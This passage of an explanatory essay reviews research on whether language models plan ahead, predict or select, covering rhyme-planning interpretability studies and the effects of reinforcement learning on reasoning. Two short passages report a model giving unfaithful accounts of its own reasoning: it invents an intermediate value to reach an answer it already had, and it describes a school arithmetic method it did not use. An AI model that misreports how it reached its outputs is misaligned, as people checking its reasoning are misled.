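The best-known experiments are in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so the team trained a second network to imitate part of the first using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit". The team then traced which features strengthened which others on the way to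 a given output.

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later made the final word more likely. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining only at the last word.

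Three kinds of intervention tested this account.

- The team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. This changed the probability of the final word only at the line break.
- They traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".
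- They injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This is strong evidence that the model can represent an ending early and that the ending affects the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues go further and say that the model considers several alternatives instead of simply predicting its own output. The "habit" result partly supports this. "Habit" was already active, and the model used it when the team suppressed "rabbit", so it was a real alternative, unlike the routes Demski's missile did not fly.

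The 25 poems provide less evidence about selection. After researchers injected "green", the model wrote a line that led to it, even though "green" does not rhyme with "light". The injection bypassed whatever normally favours one ending over another, so the experiment shows how a selected ending affects the line but not how the model selects it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

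### The same question in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so outside researchers study models whose parameters anyone can download. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a network's internal activity at the end of many lines that shared a rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and subtracted the first average from the second. Adding this difference to the network's activity at a single token, a technique called steering, pushes the model from the first rhyme towards the second.

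Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, and in most of them it worked about as often as the model rhymed without steering. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the middle of the second line prepared for its ending, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had the model supply that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested.

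In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular later word and also to choose earlier words that fit that word. Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Switching off features such as "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely, so the models that succeeded were using the upcoming noun to choose the article.

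In most couplets, by contrast, the network seemed to retrieve the rhyme only when the second line was nearly over, which is close to improvisation. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the new middle of the second line did not make that rhyme easier to reach. A model steered towards the new rhyme was equally likely to produce it at the end of the original second line.

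Both groups tested Qwen 3 models, so they disagree about some of the same networks, perhaps partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than an unsteered one. Hanna and Ameisen's test is stricter and could miss a weak effect, and their results for the largest Qwen models did lean towards planning.

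In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where a network stores the coming rhyme. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other poem's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, so those models contained the information at the line break but did not use it there. Replacing the activity at the rhyming word worked well in both.

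*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the clearest negative result, from tests on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin injected a rhyming word at the line break and let the model write the line. In 703 of 720 samples, the word appeared at the start of the line, and the rhyme at the end did not change. The injected features apparently promoted the word as the next output rather than as the line's ending. Jacopin had searched for features that directly promote a word, so the experiment could have missed a plan stored in another form. But replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin says this limits how far the Anthropic result extends but does not refute it.

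Storing a rhyme is also different from storing a set of candidate endings. A network can carry the sound "-ight" through a line without representing any of the many words that fit it until the end. Most of the open-model experiments show networks using the rhyme this way. The evidence that networks represent specific competing endings before the line begins still comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

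How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar computed mainly what they needed for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried much more information about later tokens.

### Preparing for later tokens

Pretraining scores a network on one next token at a time, but the network can still learn to prepare for later tokens because attention lets the computation at one token use results from earlier tokens. If the network makes an error at token 20, the training program can trace part of it back to the computation at token 5 and adjust the parameters so that this computation produces more useful results.

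Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. The gradient of the total loss is then

$$\nabla L=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ make it more useful to later positions.

As janus pointed out, pretraining doesn't reward a network for writing text that is easy to continue. The later loss terms therefore reward storing a guess about the rhyme, but not writing an easy line that leads to it. A base model can still learn to write "like" to lead up to "rabbit", because people write that way.

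Reinforcement learning rewards a model for words that make the rest of its reply easier. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could put more pressure on models to plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, although that comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) designed an experiment to separate two kinds of preparation. In "pre-caching", a network computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the computation that helps with the next token also happens to be useful later. They trained some networks "myopically", without the $j>i$ terms. A myopic network can still leave breadcrumbs, but nothing trains it to pre-cache, so its extra loss compared with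 an ordinarily trained network measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first experiment used a made-up task in which some answers depended on a complicated function of the previous ten inputs. Networks with ordinary training had errors of 0.003 to 0.096. Myopic networks had errors of about 1 or more, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. So networks can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

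Ordinary text required much less preparation for later tokens. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the myopic model gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability, taking a geometric average. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of earlier text. In another family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

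Later work complicates this picture. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories and found losses of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This means the myopic models gave the correct token less than half as much probability, measured by the geometric mean. Both kinds of model learned simple grammar about equally well, so pre-caching must have helped with something else.

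Rofin and colleagues also identified a third source of apparent preparation. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it has no immediate use. They found that the features in Gemma 2 2B with the most influence on later tokens, relative to the next one, were less useful than others for reading those later tokens in advance. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Their test looked up to five tokens ahead in general text, so it doesn't rule out planning in a poem, where one distant word constrains a whole line.

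Even a clear case of pre-caching would not be selection. In the synthetic task, the network stored one number at each position for later use and had no alternatives to compare.

### Where a text can fork

Some candidates may exist only as different continuations of the same text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that change how a reply ends. They had GPT-3.5 write a reply, then went back to each token, substituted other likely tokens, and had the model finish the text many times from each substitute. If the final answers changed sharply at a token, they called it a forking token.

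Suppose a model is working out who the British head of state is and has written "The current year is". If it continues with "2021", it will probably answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it continues with "2024", it will probably answer King Charles. If the two years had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and each always led to the matching monarch, the probability of the answer "Queen Elizabeth" would be 0.7 before the model samples the year. Afterwards it would be 1 if the year was 2021 and 0 if it was 2024.

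Bigelow and colleagues found real cases much like this. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until a single token early in the reasoning, after which nearly all the probability shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. In other cases, the likely outcome changed at a punctuation mark or a small word, such as "that" instead of "who". The researchers suggest that in such cases the answer is not settled in advance and is in effect determined as each token comes out. If the software draws the deciding token at random, the answer results from chance and not from selection by the network.

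A model can also have an answer before its written reasoning starts. In another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, the model worked backwards from a target answer it already had, making up an intermediate value that would lead there. Written reasoning can look much the same whether the answer came before it or resulted from it, so reading it is not enough to tell which happened.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for forks by measuring the entropy of each next-token distribution in more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning from a Qwen model. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth exceeded 0.672. For comparison, the three-answer example has an entropy of about 0.90 nats. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which can change the direction of an argument. The lowest-entropy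 tokens tended to finish a word or an expression.

High entropy alone doesn't make a token a fork in Bigelow's sense, because a model might just be dividing its probability between "so" and "thus". But Wang and colleagues also found that high-entropy tokens matter for reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 when they updated it using only the highest-entropy fifth of its tokens than when they used every token. An 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Training on the other four fifths alone made performance much worse.

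After reinforcement learning, the positions where the model was most uncertain still overlapped by about 87 per cent with those of the base model. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning selects mainly among continuations that were already plausible after pretraining. But that selection happens during training, and the trained network does not necessarily repeat it at each uncertain position.

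### Several active features, or a comparison

The case for selection inside the network depends heavily on how one interprets the "rabbit" and "habit" features. Both were active, and suppressing one made the other word more likely. But the probabilities of all possible words must add up to one, so lowering any of them raises the rest. In the three-answer example, removing A raises B from 0.3 to 0.75, even if nothing in the network compared the two. If this adjustment counted as a comparison, every classifier that outputs probabilities would count as selecting.

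Better evidence of selection would be a link through which one candidate word weakens another before the output. The links Lindsey and colleagues describe run from the rhyme to the candidate words, and from those words to the line. A direct test would be to strengthen "habit" alone and see whether the "rabbit" features become less active. Another would be to change the first line so that "habit" made more sense, and see whether it became the stronger candidate before the model began to write.

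Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small part of what the model does. Their second network reproduces the original imperfectly, and it takes the original's attention patterns as given without explaining them. The researchers also label and group the features by hand. A feature labelled "rabbit" may respond to a wider idea, since one of the lines the model wrote after they injected that feature ended in "hare".

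Interventions can mislead too, since a strong one may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied some features by seven and others by minus three. Jacopin found that the best strength varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups, and that changing one injected feature could raise an effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even random features had most of their effect on the next token when Jacopin injected them just before it, so an effect at a single position is weak evidence of a plan there.

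### The task and the procedure

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that any system that processes information needs describing at three levels: the problem it solves (computational), the representations and procedures it uses (algorithmic), and the physical machinery (implementation). In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies these levels to language models. Next-token prediction is the problem and chips multiplying matrices are the implementation, but neither identifies the algorithm. Kelly compares these descriptions to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the valley. Marr's levels all describe the same finished system, whereas Alexander's separate a training process from the thinking it produces.

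A network could predict the last word of a couplet in several ways. It could retrieve the sound of the first line and raise the probability of every word that shares it, as the Qwen and Llama models seem to do. Or it could represent both "rabbit" and "habit" from the line break onwards, check which makes more sense, and keep that one. In that case, "predicts" would describe the task and "selects" would describe the procedure. Both networks could give exactly the same probabilities, so only evidence from inside them could show which procedure each one uses.

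Kelly treats the task as clear, which is reasonable for a base model. But after reinforcement learning, the task may be better described as earning reward, in which case "predicts" is questionable at the computational level too. Selection can also be the task and prediction the method, as when a model trained to select the best of several solutions does so by predicting which are correct.

Sometimes neither "selection" nor "prediction" describes how the network reaches its output. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, they found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92, the other worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The output was still a next-token distribution, but the network reached it by a kind of arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school,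 adding the ones and carrying the 1.

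## What each description implies about capabilities

People often infer limits on what language models can do from how the models are described. One argument is that a language model only predicts human text, so it cannot do better than the people who wrote that text. Another is that reinforcement learning only selects among outputs the base model could already produce, so it adds nothing new.

### "It only predicts human text"

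Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, since it rewards outputs that match no existing text. But the argument fails even for a base model. If the probabilities in the three-answer example matched how often people write each answer, and A were correct, people would be right 60 per cent of the time. A system that always chose the most likely answer would be right every time, but only where most people are right.

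Prediction can also require abilities that the writers never needed, as in Yudkowsky's example of the scrambled codes. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a similar example. Someone can multiply two large primes and then write a sentence that gives the product before the factors. A model that has read only as far as the product has to factorise it to predict the factors. Any model of limited size will probably fail once the numbers are large enough, but that limit comes from the difficulty of factoring, not the writer's ability.

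A cruder version of the argument treats prediction as the recycling of familiar word patterns. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this by describing invented languages whose rules go against common patterns, without sample sentences. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and some models produced exact translations. The base model they tested changed its output less, and familiar wording still strongly influenced all the models. The result counts against shallow prediction but not against prediction in general, because a person given the same instructions would also try to follow them.

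A trained language model can go beyond what people have already achieved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder, a news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Nobody had written such a proof before, though one can still describe it as a prediction of what an exceptionally good mathematician would write. On that description, a predictor isn't limited to what people have already achieved.

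### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

There is better evidence for a different limit, on what a network can learn from next-token training even when its data contain the right answers. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and never meet again. The model receives the central point, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the links, and must write out the points from the centre to the goal. An easy method is to start at the goal and follow the links backwards, since only one path leads there.

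They trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a quite different design. The networks learned to complete the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of exactly the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time.

The failure occurs because, at each step, training gives the network the correct path so far, whatever it would have written itself. To predict the third point, it only has to look up the link out of the second. This shortcut works everywhere except at the first step, where several links lead out from the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

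Once a network has learned the shortcut, it makes almost no errors on the later points, so those points no longer push its parameters towards the backward method. Only the first step still provides a useful signal, and the network needs every stage of the backward search at once to get it right. If there were ten possible operations for each of five stages, only one combination in 100,000 would give the right first step, and getting four of the five stages right would be no better than guessing.

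Two tests support this explanation. Given a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Networks trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, were much more accurate. Reversed training is still next-token prediction, so the limit depends on the order in which a text gives its answer. Another training method hid the earlier part of the correct answer from the networks, which then solved some of the easier puzzles but usually found the task too hard to learn.

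This is a different problem from small errors accumulating over a long reply. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model prone to such errors may still have learned a good plan, and that software which checks the model's work and backtracks could recover that plan. They argue that no such software can recover a plan from the path-finding networks, because those never learned one. But such software could still find correct answers. If a network's guesses were spread evenly over five paths, a system that drew 20 guesses and kept one that reached the goal would succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

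Cao and Vempala's main theorem seems to point the other way. Suppose that a small checking program can tell a model's text from the training text by looking at $k$ tokens at a time, and that the rates at which it flags the two kinds of text differ by $\varepsilon$. Making the flagged continuations less likely would then lower the model's average loss per token by at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}$$

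A slightly larger network can include this correction. So if a slightly larger network no longer lowers the loss by that much, no such checking program exists. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 10, that amount is 0.00025. If all the derivations in the training text are correct and a small program can check them, a model that passes this test must get nearly all of its own short derivations right.

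The theorem doesn't contradict the path-finding result, because it assumes that training reaches the lowest loss available to a network of a given size. A network that guesses evenly among five first steps has a loss of 1.61 on that token. The backward method would reduce that loss to zero, but training by gradient descent never produced that method. The theorem is also about recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models, and the running time of the network it guarantees may grow exponentially with $k$.

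### Many attempts at the same problem

The evidence for the selection argument comes mainly from giving models many attempts at the same problem. Researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. This is how often best-of-n would succeed with a perfect checker and $n = k$.

One model can do better than another when each gets a single attempt per problem, but solve fewer problems when each gets many. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model still solves only one.

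Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. The trained versions solved more problems at small $k$, but the base versions usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

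The contrast grew with longer training. The table shows the percentage of problems in two sets of competition mathematics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved as GRPO training continued.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
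| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The reversal doesn't always happen. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods, all six beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three beat it very narrowly on Omni-MATH.

The researchers also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses can inflate such counts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution.

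These results show that the training mostly raised the chance of answers the base model already gave occasionally, and lost some rare ones. They don't show that the training added nothing, because someone who asks once is much better off with a model that is right 28 per cent of the time than with one that is right 10 per cent. People also often have no perfect checker to pick out a correct answer from many attempts.

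Training a model to predict text can add more to its capabilities than selecting among its own answers. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation that normally uses the pretraining loss. The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Imitation added more here because the solutions came from outside the model.

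### Sharpening the base model

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers likelier, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by raising the probability of each whole reply to a power, usually the fourth, and sampling from the resulting distribution.

Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but the two methods can favour different replies. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, a reply began with "Yes" (probability 0.6, split equally between two endings) or "No" (0.4, with one ending). Raising each first token's probability to the fourth power makes the system begin with "Yes" 84 per cent of the time. Raising each whole reply's probability to the fourth power gives weights of $0.3^4$ for each "Yes" reply and $0.4^4$ for the "No" reply, so the system begins with "No" 61 per cent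 of the time. The results differ because sharpening whole replies also takes into account how likely each token's possible continuations are.

Nobody can compute these weights for every possible reply, so Karan and Du's program writes part of a reply, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. This is repeated selection by the model's own probabilities, and it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). The GRPO version was trained on mathematics.

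| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole replies | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sharpening recovered about 87 per cent of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and did better than GRPO on programming. But lowering the temperature alone recovered about two thirds of the MATH500 gain, which means much of the improvement came from a setting anyone can change. *Power-SMC* (2026) later sampled from the same sharpened distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

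Sharpening did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, while sharpening gave no consistent gain over always taking the most likely token, partly because the sharpened replies more often became repetitive or ended without an answer. Sharpening did help on MATH500, but reinforcement learning still scored about 10 points higher.

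Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models. The base model generated the reply, but wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, the software used the trained model's token. This replaced only about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Every reply produced this way began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. Using the base model's most likely token at the later points of disagreement raised accuracy to only 14.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent when using the trained model's tokens.

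So reinforcement learning changed few decisions in this model, but making the base model more confident in its own preferences did not reproduce those changes. The combined system also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be a side effect of current training rather than a necessary result of improving accuracy.

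### New combinations of old skills

ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that its base model failed even with extensive sampling. Longer training is unlikely to be enough by itself, since it lowered the Qwen model's score at 256 attempts in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

Combining skills is a more specific way to get beyond the base model. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model predicts how a string of characters will change. A model that can apply one change, $f$, and another, $g$, may still be unable to apply $f$ to the result of $g$. The paper reports that models learn such combinations through reinforcement learning, and it counts them as new skills.

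*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a less encouraging result in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on pairs of separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill but nearly always failed to generalise to problems that needed both, which the training had deliberately excluded. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. The choice of training problems could explain part of the disagreement.

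Selection can't explain all the gains from reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with scrambled number names. If the model had already seen solutions to two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended this ability to problems with three to five parts. If it had seen only single-part problems, the same training brought no improvement, perhaps because the model solved combined problems too rarely for the reward to reinforce correct solutions.

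Other experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues show how much selection can achieve when the candidates are good. Some models had learned to work forwards through a calculation, some to work backwards from the result, and some to do both. On harder problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of models that had learned both methods from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent, mostly by matching each problem to the method that suited it. Models that had learned only the forward method went from 57.0 to 58.3 per cent. But models that had learned only the backward method improved from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on the problems it suited. The training therefore also made a method more reliable, though the researchers saw no new method emerge.

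In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did see new procedures emerge in an artificial task where they could check every step. A model learned rules that replace a group of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", from pretraining texts that applied one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

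The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The shortcuts overtook the single rules late in training, after about 12,500 rounds, and the model then reused the shortcuts on other problems. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar effect when it had to simplify logic circuits.

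Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler kind of selection than GRPO, keeps a model's successful attempts and trains on them with the pretraining loss. In a comparison of the two, the model trained with rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and four of the six failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat the shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because it appears in 50 per cent of the successes and 67 per cent of the failures. Both methods select, but GRPO is better at distinguishing the steps that caused a success from those that happened to accompany it.

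*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats composition as selection. It models each chain of reasoning steps as the result of a series of choices among reusable parts. Such a process can assemble something new even though it selects only from existing parts.

### One chance in a trillion

A defender of the argument about selection could reply that the shortcuts were possible all along. Failing all 1,024 attempts at a problem shows only that the chance of success on each attempt was probably below 0.3 per cent. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so unless the sampling software removes unlikely tokens, every possible text has some chance of appearing. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would give a correct answer, so they rely on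 numbers of attempts that someone could really make. This standard is reasonable, but it makes "already possible" mean "likely to appear within a practical number of attempts".

A model may be able to produce a correct answer that nobody could obtain in practice by sampling. An answer with probability $10^{-2}$ takes 100 attempts on average, and 256 attempts have a 92 per cent chance of including it. An answer with probability $10^{-12}$ takes a trillion attempts on average, and its chance of appearing in 256 is about one in four billion. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, a trillion attempts would come to $10^{15}$ tokens, about 400 times as much text as FLAN's pretraining used.

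*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows what selection can do with an answer of the first kind. The main task is to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of a certain symbol. In one experiment, a quarter of the training texts worked through the string bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The network learned the long method and used it about a quarter of the time. Otherwise it guessed, and was right half the time. When the software always took the most likely token, the network gave a short guess, even after training on about ten million texts.

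A simple form of reinforcement learning then keeps the correct answers and trains on those. All the long answers survive and half of the short ones do. If long answers had a share $p$, their new share is

$$\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

One round of training doubles the odds of a long reply, which raises a share of 0.25 to 0.4. Once the share passes one third, the most likely reply is a long one. Reinforcement learning selected a long method that the model already had, but in the experiments this rapidly raised accuracy from chance to 100 per cent.

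By the same rule, an answer with probability $10^{-2}$ would pass one half after 7 rounds, and one with probability $10^{-12}$ after 40. The practical difference is larger than these counts, because the rule describes averages and a training program that learns from samples cannot double the share of an answer it has never drawn. It would need about a trillion attempts to draw the rarer answer once. Tsilivis and colleagues accordingly prove their result only for long answers that are not exponentially rare. In their hardest test, multiplying seven-digit numbers with few worked examples, the network never learned the long method in pretraining, and reinforcement learning failed too.

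Cumulative selection can overcome this problem if it can reward intermediate steps. Suppose the answer with probability $10^{-12}$ consists of six independent steps, each with probability $10^{-2}$. Finding it takes a trillion attempts on average if the scorer judges only complete answers, but only about 100 attempts per step, or 600 in all, if the scorer judges each step as it comes.

Training often scores only final answers, but easier problems can still reward individual steps. Suppose a problem has six steps, and training on problems that need only one of them raises each step's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The complete answer then has a probability of $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 per cent, which is high enough for reinforcement learning on the full problem to begin. A single round of selection could not have done this, because it draws every candidate from the original distribution. Abdulsalam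 and colleagues likewise made 60 per cent of their training problems short enough to solve without shortcuts. The gain will usually be smaller than in this example, because real steps are rarely independent and a scorer for unfinished work can misjudge which steps lead to a solution.

Even a perfect checker achieves little with poor candidates. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. That month, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

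Selection can explain why Fable's map survived the check, but not how Fable came to propose it, because there are too many possible maps to try them all. Three polynomials in three variables, with no term above the third degree, have 60 coefficients in total. If each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about $4\times10^{28}$ such maps. A computer that checked a billion every second would need more than a trillion years, and it would still miss any counterexample with larger coefficients or higher powers.
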